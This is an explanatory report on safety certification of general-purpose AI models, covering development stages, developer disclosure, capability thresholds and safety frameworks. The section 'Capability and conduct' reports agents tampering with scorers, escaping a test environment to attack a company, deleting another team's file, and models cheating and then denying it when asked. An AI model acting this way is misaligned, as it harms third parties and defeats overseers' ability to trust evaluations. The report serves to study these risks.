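# Safety certification and the development cycle of general-purpose AI models

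## What is a general-purpose AI model, and what would it mean to certify one?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large and varied data and can then do many tasks, such as writing text, generating images, producing computer code and operating other software. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are examples. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Few companies can afford that, and many others build products on the models those few produce.

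Certification is a written assurance, from a body independent of the maker, that a product meets stated requirements. An airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers. Most general-purpose AI models are not certified, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that AI has no counterpart to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Developers test their own models, do most of the safety testing when a model is nearly finished, and largely decide for themselves when to release it. Whether an outside body could start assessing a model earlier depends on how developers build it and what can be examined during development.

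### The development cycle

Planning begins long before the training run that produces a named model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, describes that run as the last step in a long exploration, after experiments at various scales and whole models that the company never releases. The developer's researchers and executives decide the model's size, design, data and computing power, and they base much of this on measurement. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this process in unusual detail. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data, takes most of the computing power, so the team used small experiments to make the key choices beforehand. It chose the mix of data by predicting how a full-size model would score on benchmarks,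 the standard tests of capability. An inspector at this point could read the plan, the small-scale results and any list of hazards the developer had drawn up. Planning has no standard length, and published timelines tend to leave it out.

Collecting and cleaning the data overlaps with planning. Engineers and data workers remove duplicates, filter out harmful material, and can take out text that holds dangerous knowledge or violates someone's privacy. This is the best time to inspect the data, because the finished model contains no readable record of it. Most developers keep their data private, even if they publish their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), however, released the training text for a family of open models, along with every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

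Pretraining then takes weeks or months and, for the largest models, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) relies on an estimate that the original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods.

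People still make decisions during a training run. The K2 Team changed the data mix almost halfway through pretraining its largest model, and 40 times it went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), usually after a sudden jump in the model's error. Over 450,000 steps, it saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and kept roughly one in twenty for evaluation. An outside tester could examine the same checkpoints. Results from a single checkpoint can be misleading, though. One of the smaller K2 models dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, partway through training. Its score had recovered by the next checkpoint tested, and the training error showed no matching sign of trouble.

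Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. The developer decides which requests the model should refuse, how it should use tools, and when it should express uncertainty. Staff show it worked examples, reward good outputs, test it, and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. For the main Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of 56 days and post-training took about 9, so a safety check that began with post-training would have started after about five-sixths of the time had passed. That model was fairly small, and the split may well differ at the largest companies, where, according to Bengio and colleagues, post-training contributes a growing share of the gains.

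It can be hard to identify which model a certifier should inspect, because developers may train several and merge them. Post-training of the largest K2 model took 13.3 days. The team trained five specialists from one checkpoint, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them into a single model in a few minutes. A certifier who had tested all five would still have had to test the merged model.

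Capability evaluation is hardly a separate stage. The K2 Team measured capability throughout and checked safety at the end. Companies that invite outside testers give them little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen gathered the published figures using an AI model and some spot checks. For models since 2025, testing times range from three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 to about four weeks for the evaluation group METR's tests of GPT-5. Company executives then decide whether to release the model, often under a safety framework, which is the company's own published policy on dangerous capabilities.

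By the time a model is released, the company's staff have often been using it for a while. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for GPT-4. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Internal models may have access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls, and some staff work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. An inspector could look at permissions, monitoring and logs of misbehaviour. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that how a company uses its models internally affects which models the public gets later, and how soon. A certificate required only at release would not cover this period of internal use.

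Developers can release a model through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They keep adjusting models in service in response to feedback and reports of problems, often by training them further, so the model people use after a few months may not be the one that was tested.

### Models and products

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product (or "system", in the field's term) that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The product is easier to certify because it has a purpose. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), tests on the model underlying a medical product are fairly standard, while tests on the product itself depend entirely on who will use it and in which clinical workflow, and may end in a pilot at a clinic.

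A general-purpose AI model has no fixed purpose. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often offer their models through channels that aren't specific to any industry, so other firms can build them into almost anything, including safety-critical services. This makes the ordinary test for a product, "safe for its intended use", hard even to specify. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of an electrical safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but omits the heating element, which is essential. Anyone who knows coffee pots can see that gap, but no one can list everything a standard should cover for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and explains laboratory methods. Listing the model's abilities doesn't solve the problem either. The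 think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) notes in *AI governance challenges part 2* that generic skills such as understanding and writing text are dangerous or harmless depending on what a user does with them.

A certifier might vouch only that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or it might certify each product built on the model rather than the model itself. A hospital would learn very little from a certificate for a single ability about whether to trust the model with patients. Certifying each product means testing repeatedly for the same underlying flaws, often with the help of firms that had no part in training the model and can't fix it.

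### Testing, audit, certification and permission

Conformity assessment is the term standards bodies use for showing that something meets its requirements. Merkel's (2021) NIST slides, *Self Declaration and Attestation*, break it into four questions: how the thing should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and what happens afterwards.

Capability metrics and safety evaluations both provide evidence about a model, but neither is a formal judgment of it. A capability metric is a score for what a model can do, such as a benchmark result or an index that combines several benchmarks. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause harm, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards work. Carnahan and Phelps, following the international vocabulary, treat a test as a source of information that someone else may use to make a formal statement.

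An audit checks evidence, records or claims against stated criteria. When it sorted legal provisions, the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted a duty to conduct periodic audits only if the provision identified what the auditor must examine. Audits of AI systems tend to be one-off and paid for by the vendor, and they end in a non-binding report.

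Certification adds a formal statement that the requirements have been met. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the applicant, who seeks the certificate, from the assessor, who examines the object, and the certifier, who issues the statement. It allows for self-certification, in which the applicant is also the certifier, but warns of the conflict of interest. The usual standards vocabulary is stricter, and the international definition quoted in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) requires certification to come from a third party. A maker's own statement is instead called a supplier's declaration, which Merkel describes as by far the most common practice for products entering the market worldwide. In accreditation, according to ISO, the international standards organisation, an independent body formally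 recognises that a certifier is competent.

A licence is a government's permission for a company to carry on an activity, such as training models above a certain size. Approval is permission for a particular product, which its maker may not sell, or in some regimes even develop, until a regulator has accepted the required evidence. Writers on AI often call both "licensing". Nothing described above gives either kind of permission, but a certificate can be one of the conditions for getting it.

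A product certificate covers a specific version of a model, while a process certificate covers how a company works. The best-known process certification in AI is to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), this certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate shows that the organisation has a documented and audited way of finding and treating risks, but does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

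Process certificates are still useful because tests on a finished product can't recover everything. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for facts that outsiders cannot observe without inside information, such as whether a company followed labour standards in building a system or how thoroughly it tested before launch. Someone has to record these facts during development. The evidence that process certificates change behaviour comes from other fields. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified firms were more likely to have real environmental practices, and that firms with those practices had improved their environmental performance. These findings are correlations, and a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than a model's dangers.

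Schemes can also be voluntary or mandatory. The US Energy Star label for efficient appliances is voluntary, while the CE mark is mandatory for various products sold in the European Union. Cihon and colleagues read the research as showing that compliance is higher under mandatory schemes, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for starting with voluntary certification because it can operate while legislation catches up, but concedes that a label matters only where buyers or governments care about it. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary schemes would be enough for the most capable models.

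### Safety, ethics and risk

Requirements for a model could cover very different concerns, including safety and ethics. Large developers most often use "safety" to mean preventing severe harm, whether from people who misuse a model or from a model that escapes human control. Ethics includes bias, privacy, the treatment of workers who label data, and the environmental impact of training. Specialists often deal with the two separately. For example, Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias, privacy and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered.

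Certifying what a model can do and certifying how it was made require evidence from different times. Testers can look for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. The energy used in training and the wages of the data workers are already settled when training ends, so a later inspector can only read the records, if anyone kept them. Bias involves both stages, since it shows up in a finished model's answers but often starts in the data.

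Risk assessment applies to all of these. It involves estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a test score is only one input. For models in internal use, Delaney and colleagues consider means, motive and opportunity, so a very capable model with few permissions and close monitoring may pose less risk than a weaker one with unrestricted access to the company's systems. A developer can assess risk before training, when there is little evidence, and revise the assessment as more comes in. Some propose collecting that evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

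### Three decisions, three possible dates

Setting requirements, gathering evidence and giving permission can happen at different stages of development, but proposals for "early certification" often don't distinguish between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, puts permission late in the process. Regulators could eventually decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model, using tests run during and after training. Anderljung and colleagues also raise the possibility of licensing development itself, which would require permission before the costly training run.

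Setting requirements early is the least demanding of the three. Before training starts, a regulator could publish what a model must not be able to help a novice do and what records the developer must keep. Gathering evidence early requires access to data, logs and checkpoints, and some confidence that a partly trained model resembles the finished one. Granting permission early is the most demanding, because a regulator would have to allow or forbid a model that does not yet exist, based on a plan, some small experiments and the developer's track record.

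## What do developers measure and report when they release a model?

A company's launch post for a new model usually includes a table comparing its benchmark results with those of its predecessor and a few rivals. Almost all leading developers report the same handful of tests, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software. Each test produces a percentage that customers, journalists and investors can compare across models. Developers report fewer safety and ethics results, and these are harder to compare.

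### How capability scores work

Public leaderboards rank models by their results. On Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate ratings similar to those in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

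Benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as scores approach the maximum, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index takes the expected score of model m on benchmark b to be σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

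These public evaluators strongly influence how people see a model. Stanford HAI notes that the vast majority of the evaluators' tests cover reasoning, coding, mathematics or multimodal performance. Developers also use some capability results to decide when a model needs extra safeguards, but in launch posts they use them mainly to promote the model.

Outsiders can check few of the results that developers report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.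 Independent checking was thinnest on the agent benchmarks that companies now compete over, where developers were the only source for 15.1% of the pairings, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

Competition can even affect which version of a model a developer submits to a leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, but the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before the release.

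### Competition and the time left for testing

A lead on a leaderboard lasts only until a rival's next release, so a developer loses part of that lead with each week it spends testing a finished model. The downside of cutting a test short is harder to see, because it arises only if the test would have found a problem.

Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations may be true, but automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed, and one of GPT-4's testers told Criddle that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

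Some companies have released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. These reports are usually called system cards or model cards, and they describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Google and OpenAI chose these labels themselves, and no outside body had to agree that an "experimental" or "non-frontier" model needed less reporting.

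A model card published on launch day may describe tests that finished after the company had begun using the model internally. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The other eight companies did not disclose this, so their timing may have been better or worse.

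The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is fairly direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, since the companies wrote that condition into their own policies.

### What release documents leave out

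The AI Index checked whether the developers of seven well-known models from 2025 had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for responsible AI, a term that covers safety, fairness, privacy and related concerns. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large.

| Responsible-AI benchmark | What it tests |
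|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous |
| HarmBench | Whether a model carries out harmful requests, including under attack |
| Cybench | Skill at hacking-competition tasks |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy on short factual questions |
| Toxic WildChat | Handling of toxic messages from real conversations |
| StrongREJECT | How useful a model's answers to forbidden requests are after an attack on its safeguards |
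| WMDP | Knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks |
| MakeMePay | Ability to talk another model into handing over money |
| MakeMeSay | Ability to trick another model into saying a code word |

With seven models and nine benchmarks, there were 63 possible results. Developers had reported 36 for capability and five for responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT.

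Stanford HAI attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of capturing qualities such as fairness in a single score. A fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. That explanation doesn't apply to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), which testers can measure in much the same way on any model, yet developers also vary widely in whether and how they report those results.

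Companies have also become less open about how they build models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about training data, computing power and impact after release. The fall is partly due to changes in the 2025 edition, which added new indicators and rated some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time.

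### Social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of ethics reporting. It examines what developers published with 186 model releases, including technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases. It also examines 248 sources that appeared after release, mainly research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were developers' reports covering both their own models and other companies'.

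They looked for seven things: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. They left out joint tests with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Those tests mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons.

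Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A source that didn't mention the subject scored 0. A vague remark, such as a statement that the company checks for bias, scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail to understand and interpret it scored 3. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items, and a lead author settled the disagreements. The scale measures how much a source discloses, so a badly designed test with full documentation could score 3.

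Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favours third parties because the researchers searched specifically for third-party papers evaluating these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias in language models will naturally explain how it measured bias, while a launch report has many other things to cover. Even without the comparison, the developers' score is low, since 0.77 amounts to less than one vague remark per dimension.

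A statistical model that allowed for the year, the type of organisation and whether the AI model was open gave similar results. In six of the seven dimensions, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers' reports. For labour, the estimate was close to zero and very uncertain because hardly anyone reports on it, and only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned it.

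The averages for four large US developers, taken from reports published at release, show how uneven the coverage is:

| Dimension (0–3) | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
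| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index but the lowest average of the four across these seven dimensions. A company can score well on safety while publishing almost nothing about some social impacts.

Environmental reporting has declined most clearly. It averaged 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, across four models, and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, across eleven. Reporting on bias has also declined, though less steadily. The average for all seven dimensions fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 0.66 in the next. Quarterly figures vary widely because a quarter may include only a few models from a changing set of companies, so following one company over time is more useful. Meta reported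 in detail on bias and harm for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

Developers publish some results months after a model's release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large followed six months to a year and a half after release. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

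### Why developers report so little of this

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop, evaluate or govern models, five of them at for-profit companies. Their explanations mostly concerned incentives. One company employee said bias received reasonable consideration but was "not a priority right now", and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The same employee said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing.

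Sensitive content is the exception, which the interviews partly explain. A university researcher said that business customers care about toxic output because it could embarrass them, while bias and unequal performance pose less risk to their reputation. Hate speech is also easier to define and measure. For privacy and labour, interviewees described a shortage of good methods and of staff to develop them.

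Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the environmental figures well. Companies published energy and emissions data in 2022 and then largely stopped, so a lack of methods can't be the main reason they stopped.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But they depend on the developer's records for information about wages and energy use, so a certifier would do best to demand those records early.

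### Unpublished does not mean untested

An empty cell in a table of reported results does not show whether the company ran the test. Stanford HAI says that the leading companies carry out internal evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment tests, but rarely report them on a common set of benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

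The reply is strongest for severe risks. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, citing documented tests of dangerous capabilities and partnerships with outside testers. Four of the nine companies reviewed got an F. The reply is weaker for social impact, where at least one insider says that many evaluations are run only when there is a commercial or legal reason.

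Even when a company tests its models, the public mostly has to rely on the company's own account of the tests. The institute found that almost no company has its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that developers pay some of the outside testers, including those working with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A certifier with a right to see internal results could find out whether a missing result means that the company never ran the test or that it ran the test and didn't report it.

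### When safety scores measure capability

Publishing more safety scores would help only if they contained information that capability scores lack. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this across dozens of language models. They put each model's results on standard capability benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that accounts for the most variation between models. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

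*Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A company could raise its scores on both by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Some tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks correlated weakly with capability. Safety scores on WMDP fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon.

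When the correlation is strong, the score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work, and a certificate based on it would mostly reward model size. The test can still be useful, because a patient benefits from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful.

Later results support the other half of the finding, that some kinds of safety do not improve with capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public contest in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and found only a limited correlation between an agent's resistance and its size or capability. The AI Index includes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis of how often models give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, had a rate of 89%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller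 models, had 26%. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training that improved one dimension, such as privacy, worsened another, such as fairness. If that is common, a single safety score would hide the trade-offs a certifier most needs to see.

### Capability and conduct

Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes cheat by tampering with the program that scores their work or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity capability, escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

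In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing rates of cheating that can be compared across models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, runs each variant five times, and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

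| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

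Some of the newest and strongest models have the lowest rates, so capability and good conduct may well be related here. But models rank differently on different hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. No single capability ranking can match the rankings on both hazards, so a buyer worried about either one needs to look at the test for it.

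Small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

A low rate on ordinary office and coding tasks may not carry over to harder ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in 2026, before the newest models in the table came out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

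## How do capability thresholds decide what happens to a new model?

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a model needs more safeguards. Companies set these thresholds in advance, list them in their safety frameworks, and test their models against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, or holds the model back if it can't add them.

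Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were already working.

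METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies cover accountability and future updates, but only eight whose policies set conditions for halting development.

### Three frameworks compared

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now at version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

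| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
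| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What a threshold restricts | Use of the model, through safeguards; training and release only in certain competitive situations | Release at the "High" level; development too at the "Critical" level | Broad release, until the internal body approves a safety case |

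Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it tests its models' hacking skills and restricts their use. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. A model that was dangerously good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger a formal review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

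*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines OpenAI's High capability threshold as the power to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold as the power to open up new ones. According to the company's statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

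OpenAI had to consider the Critical level in August 2026, when internal tests over a few days found large gains in coding and hacking in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It applied the threshold cautiously, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed it. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected to the framework's 2025 version because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

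Google DeepMind's main restriction comes at release. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, describes a rule that no model may go into broad use until an internal body has approved a written safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes "early-warning" tests and says it applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches a threshold.

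Anthropic has changed its testing schedule several times. It originally planned a full assessment every three months, but found that this forced its staff to put frequency ahead of quality. In October 2024 it moved to an assessment after six months of post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn about those risks only after staff have started using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers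 the company's review before internal deployment.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic has two biology thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. There may be only hundreds of such specialists.

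At CB-1, Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also vets people who need an exemption, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and protects the model's weights against theft. It can adjust these safeguards without revisiting the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

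Anthropic rewrote the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. It then applied the threshold to several new models within about ten weeks.

On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed both above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic said it held the judgment about CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

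Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its biology results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biology safeguards as the Fable models.

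The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, quotes the evidence at length. In one exercise, people had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants on the first task and 14 of 16 on the second said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

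Those figures suggest a large improvement in less than two months, but Anthropic gave more weight to the model's remaining weaknesses. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited studies that were only loosely relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty.

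Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2 but asked what result would have counted as reaching it. Anthropic gives no number in its policy and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. So if a model improves a little with each release, Anthropic has to judge each time whether the total improvement is now too much.

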